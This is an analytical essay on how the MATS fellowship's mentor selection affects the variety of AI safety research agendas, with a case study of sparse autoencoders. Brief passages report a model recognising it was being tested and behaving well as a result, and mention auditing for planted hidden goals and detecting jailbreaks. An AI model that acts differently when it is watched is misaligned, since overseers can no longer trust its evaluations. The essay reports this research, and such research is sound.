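Judgment about which problems are worth working on probably takes longer. A fellow typically works on one problem from start to finish, and the mentor has often helped shape it. Olah's rating exercise is quick, but it passes on the mentor's opinions whether or not they are right. Many mentors may not see this judgment as their main concern. The commenter on MATS's rising bar agrees that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, rather than how much they know about AI safety strategy, and thinks this is good.

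Fellows who stay for the extension have more time to develop research taste, and MATS expects them to be highly autonomous by then. They can choose a second problem, see whether it leads anywhere and ask their mentor why it did or didn't. The Swedish students also became more like their supervisors in risk-taking the more time they spent together. But fellows usually hear from their mentor less often during an extension, so they may get most of their practice at choosing problems when they have less help. Fellows who leave after 12 weeks will have to learn this from whoever supervises them in their next job.

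## How the choice of mentors narrows or widens the range of agendas

A programme's choice of mentors decides which agendas its fellows can work on, even though a mentor may change a single fellow only slightly in three months. MATS took 87 fellows in winter 2026 and another 120 that summer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) roughly estimates, from organisations' staff pages and output, that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. The field has probably grown since then, and some fellows work on policy or leave the field, but two cohorts that together equal about a third of that number could still change what the field works on.

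If most of those fellows trained on the same two or three agendas, the result could be *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of agendas a field pursues. Low variety alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a dozen researchers can't cover forty agendas, however independently they think.

A fall in variety is sometimes justified. If repeated experiments showed that lie detectors never work on unfamiliar kinds of lies, most people would rightly stop building them. It would be more worrying if people gave up on lie detectors only because the mentors taking fellows that year worked on something else. An analyst could distinguish the two cases by checking whether people trained by different mentors dropped the agenda at about the same time, after the same evidence came out.

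### Counting agendas

Simply counting agendas can be misleading. A field with 96 people on one agenda and one person on each of four others has five agendas but hardly any variety. The *effective number of agendas* allows for this by using each agenda's share of the field, *s*:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties. The sum in brackets is the chance that two people picked at random work on the same agenda (allowing for picking the same person twice). With five equal agendas, the sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so the effective number is 5. If one agenda has 52% of the field and four others have 12% each, the sum is 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.33 and the effective number is about 3. The field with 96 people on one agenda has an effective number of 1.1.

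As with topic overlap, the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the subjects. It also does not account for errors that people on different agendas share.

### Who chooses the mentors

MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust" in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their projects. Funders also have some influence. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of fellows MATS could support in winter 2023–24 depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors.

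That winter, MATS's executives chose the mentors themselves. They considered how much each agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what experts they trusted thought of it, and whether it could open up a new direction if the current ones failed. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", because the value of adding a mentor depends on who else is in the programme. They also worried about unintentionally steering the field by supporting too many mentors with the same style of research.

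MATS brought in outside advisers to help choose mentors for winter 2024–25. The 87 applicants wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to have places for 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10, with a median of four advisers per applicant. MATS generally accepted applicants rated 7 or above. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected that its advisers as a group were still biased.

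Six of the advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), six on interpretability, and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Many worked in several areas. Most mainly rated applicants in areas they knew, which makes the ratings better informed but harder to compare. If interpretability specialists rated more strictly than governance specialists, fewer interpretability applicants would reach 7 even if the two groups of applicants were equally good. MATS reduced this problem a little by paying special attention to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas.

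A commenter on MATS's account objected that outsiders could not judge the advisers from such general descriptions. MATS had kept the advisers' names private to encourage honest ratings, but later named ten of the twelve with their consent, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. All ten advised again for summer 2025, with five new people.

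Asking established researchers about new mentors, though a natural choice, gives the agendas they already work on more influence over the next selection. The process can also favour prominent people in other ways. MATS accepted one applicant after it thought it had finished choosing, because that person was very prominent in the field. In winter 2023–24, its executives might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a less experienced mentor a first one.

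### From one dominant agenda to several

Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations by fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a network. A comment below the retrospective gives a lower figure, 44%, which is a share of fellows rather than presentations. Rocket and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control.

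A year later, the mix was very different:

| MATS track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share of mentors | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 29% | 31% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18% | 23% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 21% | 22% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 16% | 13% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 16% | 10% |

MATS accepted 29% of the mentors who applied in interpretability and 50% of those in other fields. At 50%, it would have accepted 12 interpretability mentors instead of seven. The gap may reflect MATS's plan to reduce interpretability, strict scoring by the specialist reviewers, or weaker applications. The distribution of fellows then partly offset the lower acceptance rate, since interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each and governance mentors 1.3.

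Demand to mentor has continued to exceed the number of places. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that summer, and the cohort had 57 mentors. The lists of research posters in MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) show what the fellows in the next two cohorts worked on:

| | Winter 2024–25 (77 fellows) | Summer 2025 (71 posters) | Winter 2026 (54 posters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 31% | 30% | 24% |
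| Interpretability | 23% | 15% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| Agency | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Governance | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Security | no separate track | 11% | 7% |
| Effective number | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

All three cohorts were more varied than winter 2023–24, which would have scored about 3 if its other presentations had divided evenly among four subjects. The apparent rise after winter 2024–25 comes from the new security track. With security and governance combined, the effective numbers are 4.4, 4.6 and 4.3.

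Interpretability's return to first place in winter 2026 may also be partly due to how posters were labelled. The interpretability posters that winter included tools for catching misaligned reasoning in a model's written output, which could just as easily be classed as oversight. Counting posters is also slightly different from counting fellows, because several fellows may share a poster.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) sorts 34 empirical streams from summer 2026 by subject. Thirteen were on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, eight on interpretability, two on security and one on another subject, with one stream counted twice. These figures leave out Nanda's stream and don't show how many fellows worked on each subject.

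About 600 people applied to at least one of MATS's eight interpretability streams, and about 630 to at least one of its 13 control and oversight streams. If MATS allocated places according to applicants' interests, it would probably have more places in interpretability than it does now.

MATS's agendas have since become harder to follow from outside. For autumn 2026, MATS lists seven tracks, including new ones for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field. The largest, the empirical track, includes interpretability, control, oversight and evaluations, and MATS describes it as defined by methods "rather than any single research agenda". Track totals could therefore stay the same while one of these agendas replaced another.

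### The wider field

A programme can specialise and still make the field more varied. Suppose 300 people in a field of 500 work on agenda A and 200 on agenda B, which gives an effective number of agendas of 1.92. A programme that trains 60 more people, all on B, has no variety itself but raises the field's effective number to 1.99. To judge MATS's choices, we therefore also need to know what the rest of the field is working on.

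In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The main aim was to test whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but the results also show how the field divides by subject. Of the 2,182 papers classed as AI safety, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming and 18% on alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended. The other 28% covered 16 subjects. The effective number of subjects, across all 19, is 4.9.

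A weakness of the effective number is that it barely changes when rare subjects disappear. In the same data, the eight rarest subjects, which include control, scheming and biological risks, have only 51 papers between them. Losing all eight would lower the effective number only from 4.9 to 4.7. Someone worried about losing unusual agendas should therefore also count the people working on each one.

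Shares can also mislead in the opposite direction. Silva found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 over that period, so the number on agent foundations went from six to about eight. Few people seem to have abandoned agent foundations, and nearly all the growth was in other agendas.

Only two of the 2,182 papers had control as their main subject, although oversight and control was MATS's largest track in two of the three cohorts above. Part of the difference arises because Silva counts oversight and monitoring separately. Conference proceedings also leave out much of the field's work, including blog posts and companies' own reports. Still, the difference suggests that MATS's emphasis on control adds variety to the wider field.

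Other maps of the field give different results. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations by subject, and its figures add up to 122 of 604 technical staff, or 20%, in interpretability. But it gives each organisation only one label, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic fall under interpretability, whatever they work on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of a more broadly defined literature, finds a significant share of papers on safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. Nobody seems to have mapped agendas across the whole field, with one set of definitions, over enough years to show whether the field is becoming more uniform.

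### What copying can and can't do

In a simple model, an agenda doesn't take over just because mentors train fellows in it and those fellows become mentors who do the same, although people commonly worry that it will.

Suppose 52% of mentors work on interpretability, and every mentor trains the same number of future mentors. Of these, 80% keep the agenda they trained in. The other 20% choose again, and a fifth of them choose interpretability. In the next generation, interpretability's share will be

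0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 20% = 45.6%

and in the one after that, 0.8 × 45.6% + 4% = 40.5%. The gap between the current share and 20% shrinks by a fifth each time. If everyone copied their mentor, the share would stay at 52%. Copying therefore slows the return to a more even mix but doesn't make a common agenda more common.

For the share to keep rising, something must favour the agenda that is already common. Suppose interpretability fellows were 1.5 times as likely as others to become mentors, perhaps because more organisations in their area were hiring or because more of the advisers knew their work. Before anyone changes agenda, interpretability would then make up

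(1.5 × 52%) / (1.5 × 52% + 48%) = 62%

of new mentors. After a fifth of them choose again, its share is 54%. It goes on rising slowly and levels off at about 58%. An equally large advantage for interpretability could also arise because it was producing better research, so a rising share doesn't show whether the selection was justified.

Luck can also reduce variety when there are few mentors. If 40 mentors are divided equally among five agendas, and each new mentor copies a random member of the previous generation, some agendas will happen to gain mentors and others will lose them. An agenda that loses its last mentor can't come back through copying. After five generations, the effective number of agendas would typically have fallen from 5 to about 3.4, even though nobody preferred any agenda to another. A few mentors in each generation who choose an agenda independently, or who arrive from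 outside, can bring lost agendas back.

The 80% in the model is invented, but the share of MATS fellows working on interpretability did fall from 44% to 23% in a year, too quickly for one generation of mentors to have trained the next. The change must have come mainly from who applied to mentor, which applicants MATS accepted and how many fellows each mentor received. Over a few years, these decisions can matter much more than how closely fellows copy their mentors.

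### When variety helps

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that even when scientists agree on which approach is best, they can do better if some of them pursue other approaches. Each person added to the best one usually contributes less than the one before, so at some point the next person is more useful on the second-best.

Suppose 100 researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, and only one of the two needs to succeed. Suppose also that the agendas succeed or fail independently. With *n* people, A succeeds with probability 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 20), and B with probability 0.2 × *n*/(*n* + 20). These numbers are invented. With the same number of people, A is always more likely to succeed than B.

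| People on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| 80 and 20 | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| 50 and 50 | 36% | 14% | 45% |

Moving 20 people to B, the weaker agenda, lowers A's chance of success by only 2 percentage points and gives B a 10% chance. The best split is about 72 to 28, so an equal split would move too many people to B.

Kitcher also thought that ambition could produce a good division of researchers between agendas without anyone planning it. Suppose everyone on a successful agenda is equally likely to get the credit. If 100 people work on A, each has a 0.42% chance of getting it, while the first person to switch to B has a 0.95% chance. People will keep switching until 20 are on B, when everyone's chance is 0.5%. In this example, that split is almost as good as the best possible one.

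In Kitcher's model, competition for credit produces variety. This probably works less well for fellows, who need a job soon after the programme. Fellows who choose a rare agenda face less competition for credit but also have fewer potential employers, and an employer with a large interpretability team has little use for someone trained in agent foundations. Programmes may therefore have to provide some of the variety themselves.

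Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location represents an approach to a problem and its height represents the importance of what people would find there. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Mavericks did much better, and adding some to a group of followers helped the followers too. But J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) found errors behind these conclusions and showed that looking for new approaches isn't always the best strategy. The simulation is therefore weak support for choosing mentors just because their agendas are unusual.

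Kevin Zollman (2010) made a different case for variety, based on the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In Zollman's simulations, researchers who share all their results quickly can abandon the better of two theories after misleading early evidence, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share less, or whose members are more stubborn, keep testing both theories for longer and more often settle on the right one.

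Zollman valued this variety only while the question was open, and found that groups that were both poorly connected and stubborn could stay divided for too long. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and O'Connor found that sharing less helped mostly on hard problems, where the better option is only slightly better. AI safety may often be like this, because people have few clear results for comparing agendas. A programme can't easily stop its fellows from hearing about one another's results, but it can keep a few mentors on an agenda after one discouraging paper.

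### The case for following the best agendas

Kitcher's argument supports moving people to B only when B is good enough. If B's best possible chance of success were 2% instead of 20%, moving 20 people to it would lower the overall chance of success from 42% to 41%. The argument is therefore compatible with the objection that places should go to whichever agendas will reduce risk the most, and that variety is worthless if it means training people on bad ideas.

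The argument also depends on each extra person adding less to an agenda's chance of success than the one before. If the chance instead rose in proportion to the number of people, to 50% with all 100 on A or 20% with all 100 on B, an 80–20 split would give only a 42% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Some agendas may need several people before they produce anything, because the first few have to build tools or get access to a model. Spreading fellows over a dozen agendas could then leave every one with too few people to make progress.

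The neglected theory in Zollman's ulcer example was still useful when researchers revived it 30 years later. But an AI safety agenda that might take 15 years to produce results is worth much less to anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come sooner.

Following the best agendas requires knowing which they are, though. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers agreed on ordinary pairs of proposals barely more often than chance. Advisers who rate a mentor have much more to go on than a short proposal, including the mentor's record. But if their ratings are even partly as noisy, the difference between a 6 and a 7 means little, especially when they come from about four people. In that case, MATS gives up very little expected quality by choosing a mentor rated 6 on a neglected agenda over one rated 7 on a crowded agenda. The case for choosing a mentor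 rated 3 is much weaker, and MATS's minimum of about 5 seems a reasonable way to limit how much quality it gives up for variety.

A neglected agenda may also lack good mentors. In winter 2024–25, MATS looked for more mentors, partly to increase diversity, but it couldn't bring in as many as it hoped and ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. Some mentors would have worked for another programme if MATS hadn't taken them. A new programme therefore won't add an agenda if it recruits mentors from the same small group as an existing one.

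### When a leading researcher disappears

Prominent scientists may narrow a field by discouraging people with other ideas from entering it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying what happened in the subfields of eminent academic life scientists after they died prematurely. The working-paper version covered 452 such scientists. Like the dismissals in Germany, these deaths removed leading researchers at times that had little to do with how promising their subfields were.

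After a star scientist died, their collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. These extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and to come from people who hadn't previously worked in the subfield. The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) suggests from this result that leading scientists may stay in their fields too long.

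Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered only the subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas, and that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept them out of the others. A star's influence can therefore outlast the star if former collaborators still control the subfield. This can give a common agenda an advantage that it wouldn't get from copying alone.

The study is better evidence about who enters a subfield than about the variety of questions people work on there. A subfield could gain outsiders and still have most people working on one question. The stars had also built their positions over whole careers in established sciences, while many AI safety mentors have been in the field for only a few years and want more people to join it. Outsiders may face fewer barriers in a young field.

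A fellow who enters interpretability through a famous mentor's stream, uses that mentor's code and writes a first paper with them is more like the star's collaborators in the study, whose output fell after the star died, than like the outsiders. If the mentor left for another subject, the fellow's work on the agenda might stop too. PIBBSS's neuroscientists and philosophers are more like the outsiders, because they bring ideas from another discipline. GovAI's fellows are too, to the extent that they choose topics their supervisors don't already work on.

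## When mentees inherit their mentors' blind spots

A *blind spot* is an error or omission that a mentor doesn't notice and that mentees may share because they learned from that mentor. Researchers in a field can make the same mistake across a dozen agendas if they learned from people who made it.

Suppose a mentor tests lie detectors only on short statements. She has never wondered whether length matters, so her fellows don't either. If she knew about the problem and mentioned it in her papers, it would be a known gap that a fellow could choose to work on. If a colleague had raised it and she disagreed, it would be an open disagreement, and her fellows could hear both arguments. Because it is a blind spot, her fellows hear no argument about it, and asking her what might be wrong with the research won't reveal it.

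### Ten people who agree

If ten researchers think an agenda is promising, that seems far more reassuring than one person's opinion. It is worth much less if all ten learned from the same mentor. Suppose *n* people estimate how promising an agenda is, their errors are about equally large, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging the estimates of

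*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

people with unrelated errors. For ten people whose errors correlate at 0.5, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Averaging cancels out the mistakes that differ from person to person but does nothing about the ones they have in common. Even 100 such people would carry slightly less weight than two independent ones.

If the ten people came from two streams of five, with errors correlated at 0.5 within each stream and uncorrelated between streams, they would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent people. Moving half of them to another mentor would therefore help far more than adding 90 people to the same stream.

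The 0.5 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure in AI safety. It refers to people's errors, not their opinions. Fellows who agree with a mentor because the mentor is right share no error. But a mentee who practises predicting a mentor's judgments will copy the bad ones as well as the good.

### How a worse theory can win

Blind spots matter more because evidence may never expose them. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, use a mathematical model to show how a worse theory could win permanently, even if its followers are no more biased than anyone else.

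Every scientist in the model follows one of two *paradigms*, or broad frameworks for research. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists all train students at the same rate, and students keep their teacher's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, a permanent job in which they can train students. Followers of the better paradigm tend to produce better research, but luck and skill matter too, so senior scientists sometimes reject them and accept followers of the worse one.

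Akerlof and Michaillat define the *power* of a science as the chance that an unbiased judge would reject a follower of the worse paradigm. When power is barely higher than the chance of rejecting a follower of the better paradigm, judges can hardly tell their followers apart.

They then add a slight bias towards candidates who share the judge's paradigm. In this example with invented numbers, the bias changes the relevant probabilities by a fifth:

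| Judge | Accepts followers of the better paradigm | Accepts followers of the worse paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 50% | 40% |
| Follows the better paradigm | 60% | 32% |
| Follows the worse paradigm | 40% | 48% |

If 90% of senior scientists follow the worse paradigm, candidates from the better one get tenure 42% of the time (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40%), and candidates from the worse one 46% of the time. The worse paradigm therefore keeps gaining ground. This can happen only if

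power < *α* + *ε* / (1 + *ε*)

where *α* is the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a follower of the better paradigm, and *ε* is the size of the bias. Here the threshold is 0.5 + 0.2/1.2 = 0.67, and power is only 0.6. The worse paradigm also needs enough followers to begin with. In this example, the better paradigm dies out if fewer than 22% of senior scientists follow it at the start, and otherwise it wins. If unbiased judges rejected 70% of the worse paradigm's followers instead of 60%, the better paradigm would win from any starting share.

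Without bias, the better paradigm always wins, although low power slows it down. Akerlof and Michaillat stress that a small bias can prevent this, but it can do so only when judges can barely tell the groups apart. With a bias of 5% in the example, the threshold falls to 0.55 and the better paradigm wins again.

One of their historical cases is about apprenticeship. The surgeon William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, in the United States in 1892. In 1961 a surgeon named Crile published statistics from matched patients showing that they survived just as well after much smaller operations. Seven years later, radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations, and surgeons fiercely opposed a randomized trial. The trial's results, published in 1981, agreed with Crile's. Trainees had become surgeons by showing that they could perform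 the operation, whatever they thought of Crile's figures. So power can be low even when good evidence exists, if the people who decide on promotions ignore it.

Akerlof and Michaillat chose this case to illustrate their model, so it isn't an independent test. They also assume that nobody ever changes paradigm, which makes a false paradigm look more durable than it may be.

### How poor methods spread

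Mentors can also pass on careless research habits, which may spread because they are careless. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents the simulation that O'Connor later adapted to study risk-taking. In it, 100 laboratories test new hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Each laboratory detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time. Laboratories that put more effort into rigour get fewer false positives but finish fewer studies. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

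Their equations give these results for laboratories at three levels of effort:

| Effort (1 to 100) | Studies per 100 rounds | Publishable results | Share of those that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 62 | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 88% |

As in O'Connor's version, successful laboratories give rise to new ones, and here the new ones use nearly the same methods. Laboratories that put the least effort into being careful publish over eight times as much as those at the starting level of effort, so their methods take over, although nobody in the model cheats or tries to cut corners. Replication slows the decline in effort, but effort still falls to its lowest level when half of all studies are replications and a laboratory loses 100 times the credit for a paper if its result fails to replicate.

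*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* used a separate model and also found that careless researchers gained at the expense of diligent ones, especially where false positives were common. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* gives more reason for hope. It argues that a false claim accepted by a field will eventually conflict with other facts and force people to re-examine it. This works best when many results depend on the claim, but a mistaken view about which problem to work on may not conflict with any facts.

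In AI safety, the equivalent of low effort might be comparing a new method only with weak alternatives. A fellow who learns to do this will have more successes to report, and the mentor may honestly consider it normal practice.

### Which questions AI safety can test

Becoming a mentor is the nearest equivalent of getting tenure in a fellowship programme, so power here is the chance that the people choosing mentors would turn down someone whose agenda rests on a mistake. That chance may well be low, since experienced researchers rarely agreed about ordinary pairs of proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues. But MATS deliberately gives some places to neglected agendas, which works against any bias towards familiar ones.

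Power also varies a lot between questions. Researchers can easily test within weeks whether one method beats another at spotting harmful requests. They can do the same for whether an auditor can find a hidden goal in a model, as long as someone else planted the goal and knows what it is. It is harder to test whether the same auditor would find an unplanted goal in a much more capable model. No experiment today can settle whether deception by AI systems is a bigger danger than people misusing them.

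Some of these questions become easier to test as AI improves. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model appeared perfectly behaved, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a pattern from its internal activity to make it less likely to notice, and could then test it properly. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda points out that nobody could have studied this a year earlier because models weren't capable enough.

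Other limits are harder to remove. Michaillat notes in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* that economists can hardly run experiments on entire countries. Similarly, AI safety researchers can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet. An error about a method is therefore much more likely to be discovered during a fellowship than an error about which future danger matters most.

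### The case of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a model is using, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a snapshot of the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list of *features*. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, such as a particular city. For a while, they mostly judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs could rebuild the snapshot from only a few features.

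MATS fellows were involved in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) almost from the start. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that SAE features were easier to interpret than those from other methods. MATS lists Hoagy Cunningham as a fellow on its page for the paper. A team at Anthropic developed the method at about the same time.

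SAEs then became very popular. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who blogs as agarriga attributes much of this to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring, though agarriga says he didn't follow the excitement at its peak in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, mainly through MATS. If the mentees' errors about SAEs had correlated at 0.5, the combined judgment of all 50 would have been about as reliable as that of two independent judges.

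### What changed Nanda's mind

Nanda also leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In his talk, he said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year, when the team was improving its scores for rebuilding snapshots without knowing whether better scores made SAEs more useful. The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could do that simpler methods couldn't. By December 2024, in *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) was publicly assessing both the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems.

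Two people in his MATS stream produced some of the most important evidence against SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to classify text in 113 datasets, for example by whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They expected SAEs to help when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data, but SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

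Their account of the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how easily they could have reached the opposite conclusion. In one test, SAE probes won 2.2% of comparisons with simple methods that used only the last word or word fragment of a text. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, they won 19.6%. When a simple method could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. This happened repeatedly, even though the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win". Stopping at 19.6% would have given them a more exciting result in less time, and that kind of carelessness spreads in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

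At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Simple probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did noticeably worse on new jailbreaks. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The team didn't think its own result justified the change by itself, but was also persuaded by similar results elsewhere, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and by how rarely anyone had shown SAEs beating a good simple method.

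In December 2025, Nanda also revised the larger agenda. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that matter for AGI, with regular tests of whether the work is helping. He attributes the change mainly to disappointing progress in ambitious interpretability and to more capable models, which had made new questions testable.

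Nanda still thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't considered, but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept that someone is already looking for. He told 80,000 Hours about a contest in which teams searched a model for a hidden goal, and a team with an SAE won easily. Most of the teams eventually found the goal, though, so the SAE may have helped without being necessary.

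### Whether fellows spread the error or exposed it

MATS fellows tried to improve SAEs and also questioned what they could do, and some fellows did both. Bart Bussmann was one of the fellows behind a new version of the method, designed with Nabeshima and colleagues to fix some of its flaws. He also worked with Leask and colleagues on a paper that cast doubt on the hope that SAEs could find a complete list of a model's basic concepts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, another group that included fellows, looked for better ways to evaluate SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used models of board games, where it is easier to say which concepts a good SAE should find.

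Papers openly discussed the fact that nobody knew a language model's true concepts. The assumption that better reconstruction meant real progress was closer to a blind spot, and later work suggests it was badly mistaken. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. In real models, SAEs with partly random settings scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and concept detection (0.69 versus 0.72). In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, the usual tests had very low power, because a method that had learned very little could nearly pass them.

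The case is encouraging because a leading supporter of a method helped his own fellows publish evidence against it and then publicly changed his mind. Nobody in Akerlof and Michaillat's model does that. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, journals never accept negative results on new hypotheses, whereas a major machine learning conference published the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues posted theirs online.

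But Nanda, their mentor, was a co-author and already had doubts, so the fellows weren't dissenting from him. With a mentor who was sure of the method, they might never have tried so hard to find a strong alternative. We also hear only about blind spots that someone eventually noticed, so the known cases probably make the problem look easier to solve than it is. One long-standing critic of interpretability thought its disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's habit of revering a few brilliant people.

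Mentees can copy a mentor's decision to drop a method as easily as a decision to take one up. A fellow who drops SAEs only because Nanda did adds no more evidence about them than one who took them up for that reason. agarriga reports that people now say SAEs don't work and that he should study something else. He considers this an overcorrection and thinks better designs could still succeed. Work on SAEs continues, and a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), appeared in October.

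### The dispute over deference

*Deference* means adopting someone's conclusion because they hold it, without being able to reconstruct their reasons. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS responded to the worry that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. MATS wrote that it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", which means learning a mentor's view of the field without automatically accepting that view. One month into the in-person phase, fellows had to submit a research plan explaining how their project would help with a *threat model*, a specific account of how AI could cause harm. Fellows generally shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

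A commenter replied that newcomers should start by deferring to experienced people, because those who don't may get their ideas from equally inexperienced peers. Too little deference can therefore also fill a field with naive opinions. MATS agreed that this was a danger and that fellows who learned nothing from experts would repeat basic mistakes. It wanted fellows to learn their mentors' views first and then debate those views with peers.

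Deferring to a mentor is riskier when choosing an agenda than when choosing an experiment, because a bad choice of experiment usually comes to light much sooner. Deference also does less harm when people admit to it. If a fellow says "I work on this because my mentor thinks it's promising", nobody will mistake that for a second independent opinion.

Critics of MATS complain instead that some fellows don't know the basic arguments about AI risk. One has claimed that half the people finishing the programme couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who took part in two cohorts thought there was some truth in this, but found that most participants were very concerned about the risk. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows' knowledge of AI safety, but a mentor would struggle to notice a gap that they share.

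Ryan Kidd of MATS has answered that mentors increasingly value execution, and that many expect fellows to learn strategy and research taste on the job. He also thinks mentors may start to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments. One critic objected that even mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field, so fellows can't count on learning it from them.

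The SAE case supports each side on a different point. Kantamneni and Engels exposed the method's limits through careful execution, by looking for the strongest simple alternative, and they didn't need a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. But they couldn't have learned from careful probing whether safety requires a complete understanding of neural networks. Another critic had watched MATS in winter 2023–24, when interpretability was its dominant agenda. He thought the field would now be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability who lacked the skills to judge how useful it was.

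### Whether any safeguard works

MATS's account of its safeguards includes no data on how well they work. Reviewers' scores for research plans barely correlated with mentors' ratings or later publications, but neither the ratings nor the publications measure whether writing a plan helps a fellow find a mentor's mistake. A fellow could write a good threat model by repeating the mentor's. Housing fellows from different streams together gives them a chance to hear objections, but doesn't ensure that anyone raises them.

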